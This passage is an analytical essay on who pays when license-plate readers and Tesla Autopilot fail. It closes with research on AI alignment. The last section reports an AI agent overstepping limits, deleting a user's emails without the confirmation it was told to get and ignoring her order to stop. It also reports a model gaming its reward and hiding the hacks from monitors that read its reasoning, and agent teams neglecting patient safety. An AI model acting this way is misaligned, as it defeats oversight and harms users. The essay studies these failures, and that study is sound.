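The trial judge called this a reasonable mistake and threw the case out. The Ninth Circuit reversed that decision in May 2014, stating that an unconfirmed alert does not by itself give police reasonable suspicion. The Electronic Frontier Foundation wrote that the court had "put police on notice" that they need human verification before a stop. That's a fair reading, but the precedent is weaker than it suggests because San Francisco did not contest the point and the court relied on the city's own training and practice. A police force with looser rules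 could try to argue otherwise. The ruling also doesn't bind courts in Ohio, Colorado or Wisconsin, where police made the Toledo, Aurora and Brookfield stops.

The court left it to a jury to decide whether Kim could reasonably rely on Esparza's silence. The city argued that a truck's plate on a Lexus was further evidence of crime, since thieves move plates between cars. The judges replied that the mismatch could equally have been a reason for Kim to check again, because the system often made mistakes. Both inferences are reasonable, but Kim could have found out which was right by reading two more characters of the plate.

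The jury also had to decide whether the stop amounted to an arrest and whether the force was excessive. This part of the opinion may matter more than the part about alerts. Police may point guns at people and handcuff them during an investigative stop only in special circumstances, such as when a suspect resists, police have information that the suspect is armed, or a violent crime has just happened. None of these applied to Green. The court wrote that suspicion of driving a stolen car does not by itself show that someone is dangerous, but police make many high-risk stops on the assumption that it does.

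A court might rule differently on the Brookfield stop. The alert described an armed homicide suspect, and courts judge officers by the information they had, even if it was out of date. An outdated entry can therefore make a gunpoint stop easier to defend if the entry is alarming enough.

An officer who makes an unconstitutional stop may still not have to pay damages. Qualified immunity protects officials unless they violated a right so clearly established that a reasonable officer would have known the conduct was unlawful. The Ninth Circuit held that the limits on such aggressive tactics were already clear in 2009, but it could not decide whether Kim was immune because the parties disputed what he knew and how much force the officers used.

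No jury ever answered the questions. San Francisco settled with Green for $495,000.

### When the record is wrong

The Supreme Court considered an outdated entry in a warrant database in *Herring v. United States* (2009). In 2004, an investigator in Coffee County, Alabama, asked a neighbouring county whether it had a warrant for a man named Bennie Herring. The clerk there found one on her computer. Officers arrested Herring and found methamphetamine and a pistol. Within 15 minutes, the clerk discovered that the court had recalled the warrant five months earlier and that nobody had updated the database.

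The justices voted five to four to let prosecutors use the evidence. The arresting officers had done nothing wrong, and the majority thought that throwing out evidence over somebody else's isolated carelessness would deter too little misconduct to justify it. They left room for a different result if police were reckless about their records or if errors were systemic. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented, arguing that the ruling would give police too little reason to keep their databases accurate.

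Out-of-date records accounted for 15 of 32 stops for stolen cars in Oak Park, so a defence lawyer there could have made a good argument that the errors were systemic. But excluding evidence helps only people whom police have found with something incriminating. Virginia's penalty for skipping a check has the same limitation.

An innocent driver needs damages, but these are difficult to get in federal court when a stale entry led to the stop. The officer relied on a record that looked valid. The clerk who forgot to clear it was careless, but the Supreme Court held in *Daniels v. Williams* (1986) that carelessness alone does not violate the constitutional right to due process. A city is liable only if its own policy or custom caused a constitutional violation. The driver can still sue for negligence under state law, but states often limit such claims. Wisconsin, for instance, generally caps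 claims against local governments at $50,000.

So Amber Newell, the driver in the Brookfield stop, may have a weaker case than Green did, even though she was no more involved in the crime. The law makes it much easier to hold an officer responsible for not looking at a plate when he could have than to hold an agency responsible for failing to delete a database entry.

### What the cities paid

Aurora agreed in 2024 to pay $1.9 million over the stop in which officers made Brittney Gilliam's family lie on the pavement. Gilliam and the four girls shared it equally, at $380,000 each. The city paid even though the police department had concluded that its officers followed their training.

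Toledo paid Brandon Upchurch $35,000, less than a tenth of each share of the Aurora settlement, although a police dog bit him and he spent hours in jail. Settlements are based on guesses about what a jury would do, so they don't measure harm. Police in Toledo claimed that Upchurch had repeatedly refused to obey orders, while in Aurora the public had seen video of children crying on the ground. Either the claim or the video could account for much of the gap, but we can't tell from the settlements whether either did.

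A similar error happened without a plate reader in March 2010, when a San Diego officer checking whether a Pontiac was stolen typed the wrong plate number. Police pepper-sprayed and tasered the couple inside. San Diego Reader's *City to pay illegally detained San Diego couple $450K* reported in 2013 that the city was about to approve a $450,000 payment, which is close to what San Francisco paid Green. What officers did to the people in the car seems to matter more than whether a machine or a person got the number wrong.

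Officers rarely pay anything themselves. Joanna Schwartz, a law professor, studied dozens of American police forces in *Police Indemnification* (2014) and found that governments paid 99.98 percent of the money that plaintiffs recovered in civil-rights cases. Police departments may not bear much of the cost either. Suppose one wrongful stop in 200 leads to a settlement of $400,000. Each wrongful stop then costs $2,000 on average, and if the money comes from the city's general budget or its insurer, the police chief has no direct financial reason to change anything.

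### Why the vendor rarely pays

Flock's position is that an alert is only a lead, which officers must verify before they act on it. This defence is reasonable in a case like Green's (which involved another company's equipment), where only the officer, sitting behind the car, could check the plate. It's weaker when the fault lies in something only the vendor controls, as in the Range Rover stops, where Flock's matching rule sent an alert for every New Jersey plate that fitted the pattern. Flock also claims that people report fewer than nine errors per million alerts, and an officer who believes that figure has little reason to treat an alert as just a lead.

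The vendor's contracts can reinforce this position. In January 2025, Los Angeles police signed a memorandum with Flock for 50 cameras on loan in Pacific Palisades, after wildfires destroyed much of the neighbourhood. According to the Los Angeles Police Commission, the memorandum makes the city and its users responsible for all acts and omissions involving the captured data. It has no terms on data breaches or other liability that Flock causes, and the city attorney's signature line is blank.

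That memorandum would not prevent a wrongly stopped driver from suing Flock, because the driver never signed it. But if the driver sued the city and won, the city would have no promise from Flock to help pay. Larger customers can negotiate for such a promise, but the Los Angeles memorandum suggests that even a very large one may not. The department could not produce any written agreement covering Flock's access to images from the Axon cameras in police cars.

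A driver who sued a vendor for selling a defective product would face two further obstacles. American courts disagree about whether software that supplies information counts as a product, and the vendor would argue that the officer's decision to make the stop, not the alert, caused the harm. The driver would have the best chance if the officer had done every required check and the alert had still looked right.

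A police sergeant in Columbine Valley, Colorado, accused Chrisanna Elser of stealing a package because cameras had recorded her car in town, and he gave her a summons. The police withdrew it after she collected evidence of where she had been, including footage from her own vehicle. In October 2026 she sued both the police and Flock. *Denver woman sues police, Flock Safety after being falsely accused of stealing* (Prentzel and Lenz, 2026) puts the value of the package at $25.

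Elser alleges that tracking her car without a warrant violated her constitutional rights. That claim concerns the data collection, not the sergeant's mistake, and would be just as strong if she had stolen the package. She would also need to show that Flock, a private company, was acting for the state. If she succeeded, the ruling could affect every car Flock photographs and cost the company far more than any settlement over a misread, but it would do little to make vendors responsible for wrong alerts. The case is still at an early stage.

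### Cancelled contracts

Cities can also punish a vendor by no longer using its products. The Los Angeles Police Commission lists six local governments that turned off cameras or ended their Flock contracts in 2025 and 2026: Hillsborough in North Carolina, Flagstaff in Arizona, and Santa Cruz, Santa Clara County, Mountain View and South Pasadena in California. Los Angeles ended its arrangement with Flock in July 2026. That month the city's inspector general recommended halting new plate readers and new contracts.

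Losing customers hurts Flock directly, which a settlement between a city and a driver does not. But the six governments mostly left for reasons unrelated to accuracy. They acted after allegations of data sharing and misuse, including a University of Washington report that federal agencies had gained access to local plate data without the local police knowing. The Los Angeles review did count 161 cars that turned out not to be stolen, yet its recommendations on contracts concern data security, privacy and access. (California's state auditor had told the department to put data safeguards in those contracts in 2020.)

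A company that loses contracts over privacy will fix privacy first. Flock did so in August 2026 and said nothing about changing its partial matching. However, Gunnison's police stopped responding to Flock alerts because of a wrongful stop, and Joel Feder's city banned the cameras after he was wrongly stopped. If more cities dropped Flock over wrongful stops, the company would have a much stronger incentive to reduce false alerts.

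### The Key Largo crash

Carmakers are easier to sue than plate-reader vendors. A car is clearly a product, and an injured person can recover damages from the manufacturer by proving that a defective design or a missing warning helped cause the injury. The manufacturer usually argues that the driver was to blame.

*Benavides v. Tesla* is the most important test of that reply so far. The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) sets out the facts the two sides agreed on before trial.

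On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S with Autopilot on along Card Sound Road in Key Largo, Florida, a rural two-lane road with little lighting. Autopilot would have limited the car to 45 mph there, but he was pressing the accelerator and driving at 62 mph while Autopilot continued to steer. About a minute before he crashed, the screen displayed a message that the cruise control would not brake while he pressed the accelerator.

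McGee dropped his phone and reached down for it as the car approached a T-junction at the end of the road. The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but it sounded no warning and did not brake. Autopilot switched itself off 1.65 seconds before the impact and displayed a visual alert. At 62 mph, a car covers about 46 metres in that time, roughly the distance it needs to stop under hard braking, so the alert left McGee almost no time to react.

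The Tesla hit the Tahoe and pushed it into two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

McGee never claimed to have been driving well. He told the emergency operator, "I dropped my phone. Oh my God." He agreed that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, which is 11 seconds at the speed he was driving. He also knew it was his job to stop at stop signs, but he had believed Autopilot would avoid a parked car.

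### What each side argued

The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla should have expected drivers like McGee. According to the manual, the automatic steering was only for highways and limited-access roads, but Tesla let drivers turn it on anywhere, including on Card Sound Road. In the three months he had owned the car, McGee had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattention. He would often pull over, shift into park and back into drive, and carry on with Autopilot. Tesla had a record of this and did not significantly restrict his use of the system.

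*U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026), which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and other business groups filed in support of Tesla, lists three features that the victims argued the car should have had: software that blocked Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera that watched the driver, and automatic brakes that responded to hazards outside the car's lane.

Tesla argued in its defence that McGee alone caused the crash. In a motion after the trial, Tesla (2025) also argued that it had given extensive warnings. The victims' own experts had conceded that McGee could have reached for his phone in a car without Autopilot, and that other drivers had run the same stop sign without it. One expert had never firmly concluded that the emergency brakes should have activated.

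In June 2025, Judge Beth Bloom let the main claims go to trial. She reasoned that McGee's carelessness did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly since he had expected Autopilot to prevent the collision (Stempel, 2025, *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*). She allowed the claim about warnings partly because drivers might have trouble finding the risks in a touchscreen manual. She dismissed the claims of manufacturing defect and negligent misrepresentation.

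The business groups argue that brakes which respond to hazards outside the lane would cause more phantom braking, where a car brakes for something like a shadow. The objection is serious, and Ford gave much the same reason for making its cruise control ignore stationary vehicles at high speed. But it doesn't apply to the other two proposals, because neither a map of suitable roads nor a camera pointed at the driver can cause phantom braking.

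The groups also say that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash. But General Motors had been selling Super Cruise since 2017, with a camera that monitored the driver and a map that limited the system to certain highways. Super Cruise would not have switched on at Card Sound Road. McGee would then have had to steer for himself, which would have given him a strong reason not to lean down to the floor at 62 mph. He might have reached for the phone anyway, and the best argument for Tesla is that nobody can rule this out.

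Tesla had also heard two of the three proposals before. After a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016, the NTSB recommended that six carmakers restrict such systems to suitable conditions and find better ways to detect whether drivers were engaged. According to the court order, Tesla did not respond. The NTSB cannot force companies to follow its recommendations, but a jury can count ignoring them against a company.

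### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives the damages as $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate, $23.1 million for Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish rather than compensate. The first two sums are Tesla's 33 percent share of the compensation, so the jury must have valued the whole harm at roughly $129 million. McGee, who was not a defendant, had settled with the victims separately.

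Tesla asked Bloom to overturn the verdict. She refused in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending.

The punitive damages look like the most vulnerable part of the verdict. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. With that limit, Tesla would owe a total of about $170 million. The Washington Legal Foundation, a pro-business law group, wants no punitive damages and argues in its *Benavides v. Telsa, Inc* (2026) that Tesla did nothing reprehensible. Without punitive damages,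 Tesla would owe about $43 million.

One verdict doesn't show that juries will usually blame the maker. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment* notes that Tesla won the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, in which the driver had been drinking. *Benavides* was the first such case in which the victim was a third party. A jury can easily reject a claim from a driver's family because the driver should have paid attention, but that reason doesn't apply to someone who was standing beside a parked car.

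How fully a driver overrode the system will also matter, because a fuller override makes it harder to argue that the driver was relying on the car. In July 2026, crash investigators found that a Tesla driver in Texas had pressed the accelerator all the way down before the car hit a house and killed a 76-year-old woman, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. In Key Largo, McGee had pressed the accelerator no more than 20 percent of the way, and the car was still steering itself.

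### Prosecuting the driver

In criminal court, the driver usually faces the charges alone. On December 29, 2019, Kevin Aziz Riad was driving a Model S on Autopilot when it came off the end of a freeway in Gardena, California, ran a red light at 74 mph and hit a Honda Civic, killing Gilberto Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez. Los Angeles County prosecutors charged Riad with two counts of vehicular manslaughter. This seems to have been the first American felony case against a driver using a widely sold driver-assistance system. He pleaded no contest, and in 2023 a judge sentenced him to two years of probation.

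Prosecutors did not charge Tesla. They would have had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the company committed a crime, and the law made Riad the driver whether or not Autopilot was on. The criminal court could only find Riad guilty or not guilty. It could not assign him a share of the responsibility, as the Miami jury did when it found McGee two-thirds responsible.

### Recalls and newer laws

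American carmakers certify their own cars, and NHTSA does not approve a driver-assistance system before it goes on sale. The agency's main power is to order a recall afterwards. If it finds a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety, it can order the manufacturer to notify owners and fix the cars for free. Manufacturers nearly always start a recall before NHTSA orders one, as Tesla did with Autopilot in December 2023.

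A recall does not require anyone to divide the blame. In a 1975 case against General Motors, a federal appeals court held that a car can have a safety defect even when owners' foreseeable misuse contributes to the failures. So a driver's mistake is a much weaker defence against a recall than against a lawsuit. But victims get no money from a recall, and the manufacturer largely designs the remedy. Tesla's recall did not confine Autopilot to the roads it was built for, and NHTSA later noted 20 crashes in cars that already had the recall update.

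NHTSA could push Tesla to change the software in 2 million cars. No American agency has similar power over plate readers, so nobody can order Flock to change a matching rule across the country.

European law is due to become harder on manufacturers when the European Union's new product liability directive takes effect for products sold from December 9, 2026. The directive treats software as a product, and a court can presume that a product was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence or if the technology makes a defect excessively difficult to prove. A manufacturer whose defective product injures someone also can't reduce what it owes because a third party's mistake contributed to the injury. Under that rule, Tesla would have owed Angulo and the Benavides family full compensation and could then have tried to recover some of it from McGee. They would not have received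 punitive damages under the directive, though, and European courts generally award much less.

The directive would help less after a wrongful stop. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data, so being held in handcuffs for twenty frightening minutes might not qualify.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, whose main parts are not yet in force, takes a different approach. When a car that the government has authorised as self-driving is driving itself, the person in the driving seat can't be prosecuted for how it drives, and the company behind the system is responsible instead. People using driver assistance don't get this protection. But the Act makes it an offence to market driver assistance in a way that could make people think the car drives itself, which addresses one of NHTSA's complaints about the name "Autopilot".

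### Testing the moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argued that the human operator of an automated system can take misplaced blame for a failure, which protects the system and its makers. The title compares the operator to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors. The autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly a plane whose behaviour they did not understand.

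A case fits Madeleine Clare Elish's description of a "moral crumple zone" only if the nearest human takes the blame and had little control over what happened. Most of the officers meet at most the first condition. Adrian Wilson, whom Toledo reprimanded, could have compared the plates before he drew his gun. Kim had the length of a red light to read Green's plate. In Aurora, the department cleared its officers and the city paid.

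The Sherwood police department attributed the stop partly to Seth Kinkade's inexperience, though it had been using Flock cameras for three years without a final written policy. Kinkade could have read the plate more carefully, but he wasn't responsible for the missing policy.

The people in the stopped cars had even less control. Toledo police charged Upchurch with resisting arrest over a stop that should not have happened. Elser had to prove where she had been. They bore more of the consequences than any officer did, but Elish's term doesn't cover them because they were not operating the system.

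Riad meets the first condition, because he was convicted and Tesla was not charged. Whether he meets the second is harder to judge. He could have braked at any moment, while the Air France pilots had no equally simple action available. But experiments show that people supervise reliable automation badly, so the law treated him as having more control than drivers tend to have in practice. The same is true of McGee, though the jury in that case assigned a third of the blame to Tesla. The Philadelphia BlueCruise driver, whom Pennsylvania charged with homicide, had been drinking, which is a good reason to blame a driver whatever the car did.

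Makers have tended to be blamed when someone had both the power to obtain their internal data and a reason to examine the design. NHTSA and the NTSB had both for Autopilot and BlueCruise, as did the lawyers in *Benavides*. An ordinary criminal case against a driver doesn't require either. Plate readers have no equivalent investigator. The Los Angeles inspector general came closest, but could not establish what officers had done after most of the alerts.

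| Failure | Who erred | Who paid | Who could have prevented it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plate reader: misread (San Francisco, Toledo) | The reader, then officers who did not check the plate | The city | The officers, by reading the plate |
| Plate reader: stale entry (Brookfield) | The agency that left the alert active | No known payment | The same agency, by removing it |
| Plate reader: loose matching (Range Rovers) | Whoever shortened the plate number, and Flock | No known payment, though one city banned Flock's cameras | The agency that made the entry, or Flock |
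| Driver assistance: civil case (Key Largo) | The driver and, according to the jury, Tesla | The driver by settlement, and Tesla if the verdict survives | The driver, and probably Tesla by restricting Autopilot |
| Driver assistance: criminal case (Gardena) | The driver, using a system that did not stop for the red light | The driver, with a conviction and probation | The driver, and possibly Tesla |

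## What can these failures show about aligning more capable AI?

AI researchers disagree about whether a wrongful stop or a phantom-braking car is relevant to alignment. Some see a small version of the problem they expect with more capable AI. Others see ordinary incompetence, which better engineering should fix. A few think both groups focus too much on the machine and too little on the police department or carmaker that deployed it.

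### What counts as an alignment failure

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) helped bring the subject into mainstream machine learning with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They wrote about accidents, which they defined broadly as cases where a designer has a task in mind, perhaps only informally, and the system built for that task produces harmful and unexpected results. Their research problems include systems that exploit loopholes in their targets or meet conditions unlike their training data. They expected such problems to matter more as AI became more capable.

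By this definition, the Range Rover stops were accidents because police were looking for one missing plate and the matching rule returned lookalikes. But every misread of a dirty plate was also an accident by this definition. Examples are easy to find because the definition is so broad that it is hard to say what sort of failure it would exclude.

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the paper, later defined alignment more narrowly. In 2018 he called an AI aligned with a person if it is *trying* to do what that person wants. By that definition, a human assistant who drives to the wrong airport because of an old itinerary is aligned but badly informed. Better information would make him more useful but no more aligned. Christiano conceded that the word "aligned" becomes hard to apply to very limited systems, and a plate reader isn't trying to do anything.

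Research on *goal misgeneralisation* has made a similar distinction easier to test. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) distinguish two ways a trained system can fail in an unfamiliar situation. It may act incompetently, or it may competently pursue a goal nobody intended. The usual example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, in which Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on a video game where a coin always lay at the far end of the level, then moved the coin. The agent still got past the obstacles, but it ran to the end and ignored the coin because it had learned to reach the end of the level instead of collecting the coin.

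Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, add the useful requirement that the system be capable of doing what people wanted in the new situation. An agent that couldn't reach the moved coin would only have shown a lack of ability.

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe (2024) object to the focus on the machine. They compare the 2016 paper's categories with real accidents, including two fatal crashes. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry near Williston, Florida. The driver could have overridden the system but relied on it too much. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety operator was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could review what operators did at the wheel but rarely did. Raji and Dobbe conclude that the main causes lay in how people used the safety measures, and that safety research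 should cover the people and institutions around a system.

They rely too heavily on the Uber case. They write that the NTSB named Uber's "inadequate safety culture" as the official cause. The board actually gave the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed the company's poor oversight, which it traced to that culture, as a contributing factor. It also found serious faults in the software. The car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but kept reclassifying her, and Uber had added a one-second delay before emergency braking to reduce false alarms. Ford faced the same trade-off with BlueCruise, and it is a technical problem as much as an institutional one.

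The institutional view has older roots in engineering. Nancy Leveson, who studies system safety at MIT, has long argued that an accident can happen even when every component does what its designers intended, because the components can interact dangerously. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, applies that tradition to the International AI Safety Report. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, argue more bluntly that many deployed AI systems don't work, and that debates about giving them the right values leave out this problem.

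### Four facts about plates and brakes

The three views recommend different repairs, so they also make different predictions about what reduces harm.

| View | What should reduce harm | What should happen as the machine improves |
|---|---|---|
| Same problem as in capable AI | Better targets and rules | Harm continues as long as the target is wrong |
| Lack of ability | Better sensors, software and information | Harm becomes rare |
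| Institutional failure | Better checks, records and incentives | Harm depends mostly on who uses the machine and how |

Complaints of phantom braking in Teslas almost stopped in the years after Tesla updated its software, as the ability view predicts. This supports the view less than it seems to, because Tesla could have reduced false alarms by raising the braking threshold, which would make the car miss more obstacles without making it more capable. Complaints also rise and fall with publicity. To count the drop in complaints as a gain in ability, we would need to know that missed obstacles did not increase over the same years.

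Correctly read plates still produced false alarms, as in the 161 Los Angeles cases where the car was not stolen. Better cameras would slightly increase the number of these alarms, because a reader that gets 99 percent of plates right, instead of 93 percent, recognises about 6 percent more of the cars that police forgot to take off the list. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann describe a similar danger in AI that plans ahead. Such a system may use one learned model to predict the results of its actions and another to score those results. If the scoring is biased, better predictions make the system more effective at reaching the wrong result.

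That seems to count against the ability view, but Christiano can reply that a stale entry is false information, and on his definition a badly informed assistant isn't misaligned. This reply is consistent. But if "ability" includes knowing every relevant fact, almost any failure by a helpful system becomes a failure of ability, and the view no longer predicts much about plate readers. Raji and Dobbe's approach is more useful here because it directs attention to the agency that should have cleared the record.

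Roseville's police department says that 1,011 misreads led to no stops. In Gunnison, a single misread led officers to hold a mother and two teenagers at gunpoint. Both departments used Flock cameras, which made the same kind of error, so the difference in harm must have come from what people did next. Of the three views, only the institutional one predicts this.

But Roseville's staff had an easy job by the standards of alignment research, because anyone can look at a photograph and see that a 9 is not an 8. People who worry about capable AI mostly worry about output that its overseers can't judge so easily, such as a long program or a scientific argument. A procedure that catches visible mistakes may do little to catch mistakes in such output.

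The Range Rover match was what police asked for, since the listed characters were on the plate. It is the best case for the view of Amodei, Olah and colleagues, because neither a sharper camera nor more processing power would have helped. But it isn't goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns the wrong goal even though its designers specified the right one. Flock's engineers wrote the matching rule themselves, and it could not look for anything else.

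The closest case to goal misgeneralisation in the record is probably Walter Huang's crash in Mountain View. On most roads, a car that stays between two painted lines also stays in its lane. At the exit where Huang died, two of the lines enclosed a paved triangle instead of a lane, and his Tesla steered competently between them, which resembles the behaviour of the agent that ran past the coin.

The lines of the real lane might equally have been too faint for the camera. In that case, the car could not have followed them, and the example would fail the requirement set by Shah and colleagues. An engineer could try to separate the two explanations by showing the software images of the same exit with every line freshly painted. If it still chose the triangle, faint lines would not be the reason, but the result might show only that the software relied on a misleading visual cue. Langosco and colleagues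 note that goal misgeneralisation can resemble that more familiar fault. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) adds that nobody could yet prove conclusively, for any published example, that a system had learned a goal that merely coincided with the right one in training.

### What a plate reader cannot show

A plate reader has no model of the officers who read its alerts. If a police department raises the minimum confidence score, the reader sends fewer alerts, whether or not an auditor is counting them, and doesn't look for another way to get the rest through.

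Systems that learn by trial and error can do something like that. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that earns a reward for collecting dirt. It might learn to puncture its own bag and collect the same dirt for ever. To learn this, it has to try different behaviours and repeat those that earn rewards. Volkswagen's diesel software treated tests differently from ordinary driving, but only because engineers programmed it to.

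A system doesn't need to understand its overseers to end up deceiving them. Flock could, for example, retrain its plate-reading network to minimise the errors that officers report, though nothing suggests that it does. Officers can spot a misread in a sharp photograph but often not in a blurred one, so misreads of blurred plates would incur almost no penalty. Training would improve the network's accuracy on clear plates and let its accuracy on blurred ones decline. Reported errors would fall faster than real ones, even though the network had no model of the officers.

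Google found a real case of this kind in a language model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task properly) to the reasoning the model writes before it answers.

In *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, the researcher Cheng (2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During the run, words associated with hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26 percent more common. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent by the end.

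This could badly mislead a person who monitors the model by reading its notes. If the model hacks 100 times at the start, it mentions 89 of those hacks. If the 26 percent rise applies to the hacks themselves, the model hacks 126 times at the end and mentions 80. The monitor would see about a tenth fewer reported hacks, even though hacking had risen by about a quarter.

This was one small run that Google did not use for any product, and the 26 percent figure is based on signs of hacking, which may not match actual hacks exactly. But in a comparable Google run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before. The penalty therefore probably caused the model to stop mentioning them in the first run.

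Training made the penalised words rarer without reducing the behaviour. For a monitor, the practical result is much the same as if the model had wanted to hide the behaviour, though we need not suppose that it did. Nobody would have foreseen this from the plate-reader record, because Roseville's cameras did not start producing misreads that were harder to notice when the police complained.

### Teams of AI agents

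In San Francisco, Sergeant Kim stopped Denise Green without reading her whole plate, apparently assuming that another officer had checked it. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) reports similar lapses among language-model agents.

Researchers compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model from Anthropic. In one task, the agents had to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told that it must catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The test set contained 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so meeting the 95 percent target meant catching 27 cases, which would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The agents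 could not meet both goals, so they had to choose between treating enough patients with sepsis and staying within the budget.

Teams of agents tended to choose money. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's software than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for the next two models and 5 or less for the other two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A single agent's good result is therefore weak evidence that a team will do well, and so is a team's good result on a different task.

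Each programmer in each team was responsible for one piece of the software. Compared with single agents, the teams less often ran the finished program on real data, less often noticed that it was sending sick patients home, and less often tried to fix this when they noticed. Once the researchers controlled for those three behaviours, the single agents' average advantage shrank from 24 points to 4. The researchers call this pattern diffusion of responsibility, psychologists' term for bystanders who each leave it to somebody else to help.

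The shrinkage probably exaggerates how much of the gap those behaviours caused, because fixing software to miss fewer patients is almost the same thing as missing fewer patients. The researchers also told the language model that labelled the agents' behaviour how each run had turned out, which may have biased the labels, though they required it to support every label with a quotation. On the news task, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

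The evidence for the remedies is more convincing, because the researchers assigned them and measured the results. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The most reliable arrangement made one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, let it change any part of the program, and had the manager write down the safety requirements before work began. Roseville's procedure similarly makes a dispatcher responsible for the first check. In Gunnison, a deputy had run the same search as Officer Morris and also found nothing, but nobody was responsible for calling off the stop.

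The similarity may be superficial. Officers may hold back because of rank or because they don't want to embarrass a colleague. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest that the agents instead hold back because developers train them to follow instructions closely, and fixing somebody else's module can look like overstepping. All five models were also versions of Claude. But each team did worse than a single agent running on the same model, so testing the model on its own would not have revealed the problem, as the institutional view would lead us to expect.

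### Approving an agent's actions

Many companies rely on people to supervise AI agents that send messages, spend money or delete files. The agent proposes an action and a person approves or refuses it, much as a plate reader sends an alert and an officer decides whether to act.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested how well this works with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks they had given it, and seven went beyond what they had asked for. The group that had to approve every action individually let through 40 percent of the overreaching actions. At that rate, if each decision were independent, the chance of blocking all seven would be under 3 percent (0.6⁷).

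Yan also had a second group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and opening private data. They did worse, and about 60 percent of the overreaching actions went through. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves, and they approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead. The other 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules. In a third group, another AI model reviewed the actions and let through about 46 percent (by subtraction from Yan's figures), so replacing the human reviewer with a machine did not solve the problem either.

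This looks like the overreliance that researchers found in pilots with a false fire warning and in AI-trained doctors with a faulty chatbot. But a person who lets an agent do something extra may simply like the idea, whereas an officer who stops the wrong car has got a fact wrong. Yan counted any action outside the original request as overreach, so the 40 percent may include actions that participants were happy to allow. It is therefore best read as an upper estimate of how often people in that group failed to stop something they didn't want.

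Tiredness is another possible explanation. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners who use AI agents, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue instead of preference. It also found that how closely practitioners watch an agent depends on the risk, their trust in it and their available time. Yan's results don't fit a simple version of the fatigue explanation, because the people who set their own rules saw fewer requests (10.9 on average, against 18) and still approved more of the overreach. Perhaps setting the rules made them feel protected. Fatigue could still affect a programmer who answers such requests all day, which one short experiment would not show.

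Supervision could be worse in real use than in the experiment. Seven of Yan's 18 actions overreached, so participants had plenty of chances to learn that the agent needed watching. If an agent overreached only once in a thousand actions, its supervisor would have almost nothing to catch and, like a driver using Autopilot, would be tempted to stop watching. But people may take more care when their own money and emails are involved.

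Approval also protects people only if the agent has to wait for it. Yan describes an AI safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and did not stop when she told it to. Nothing forced the agent to follow her instruction. In the experiment, by contrast, the software held back any action that needed the participant's approval until the participant had decided.

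### Limits of the comparison

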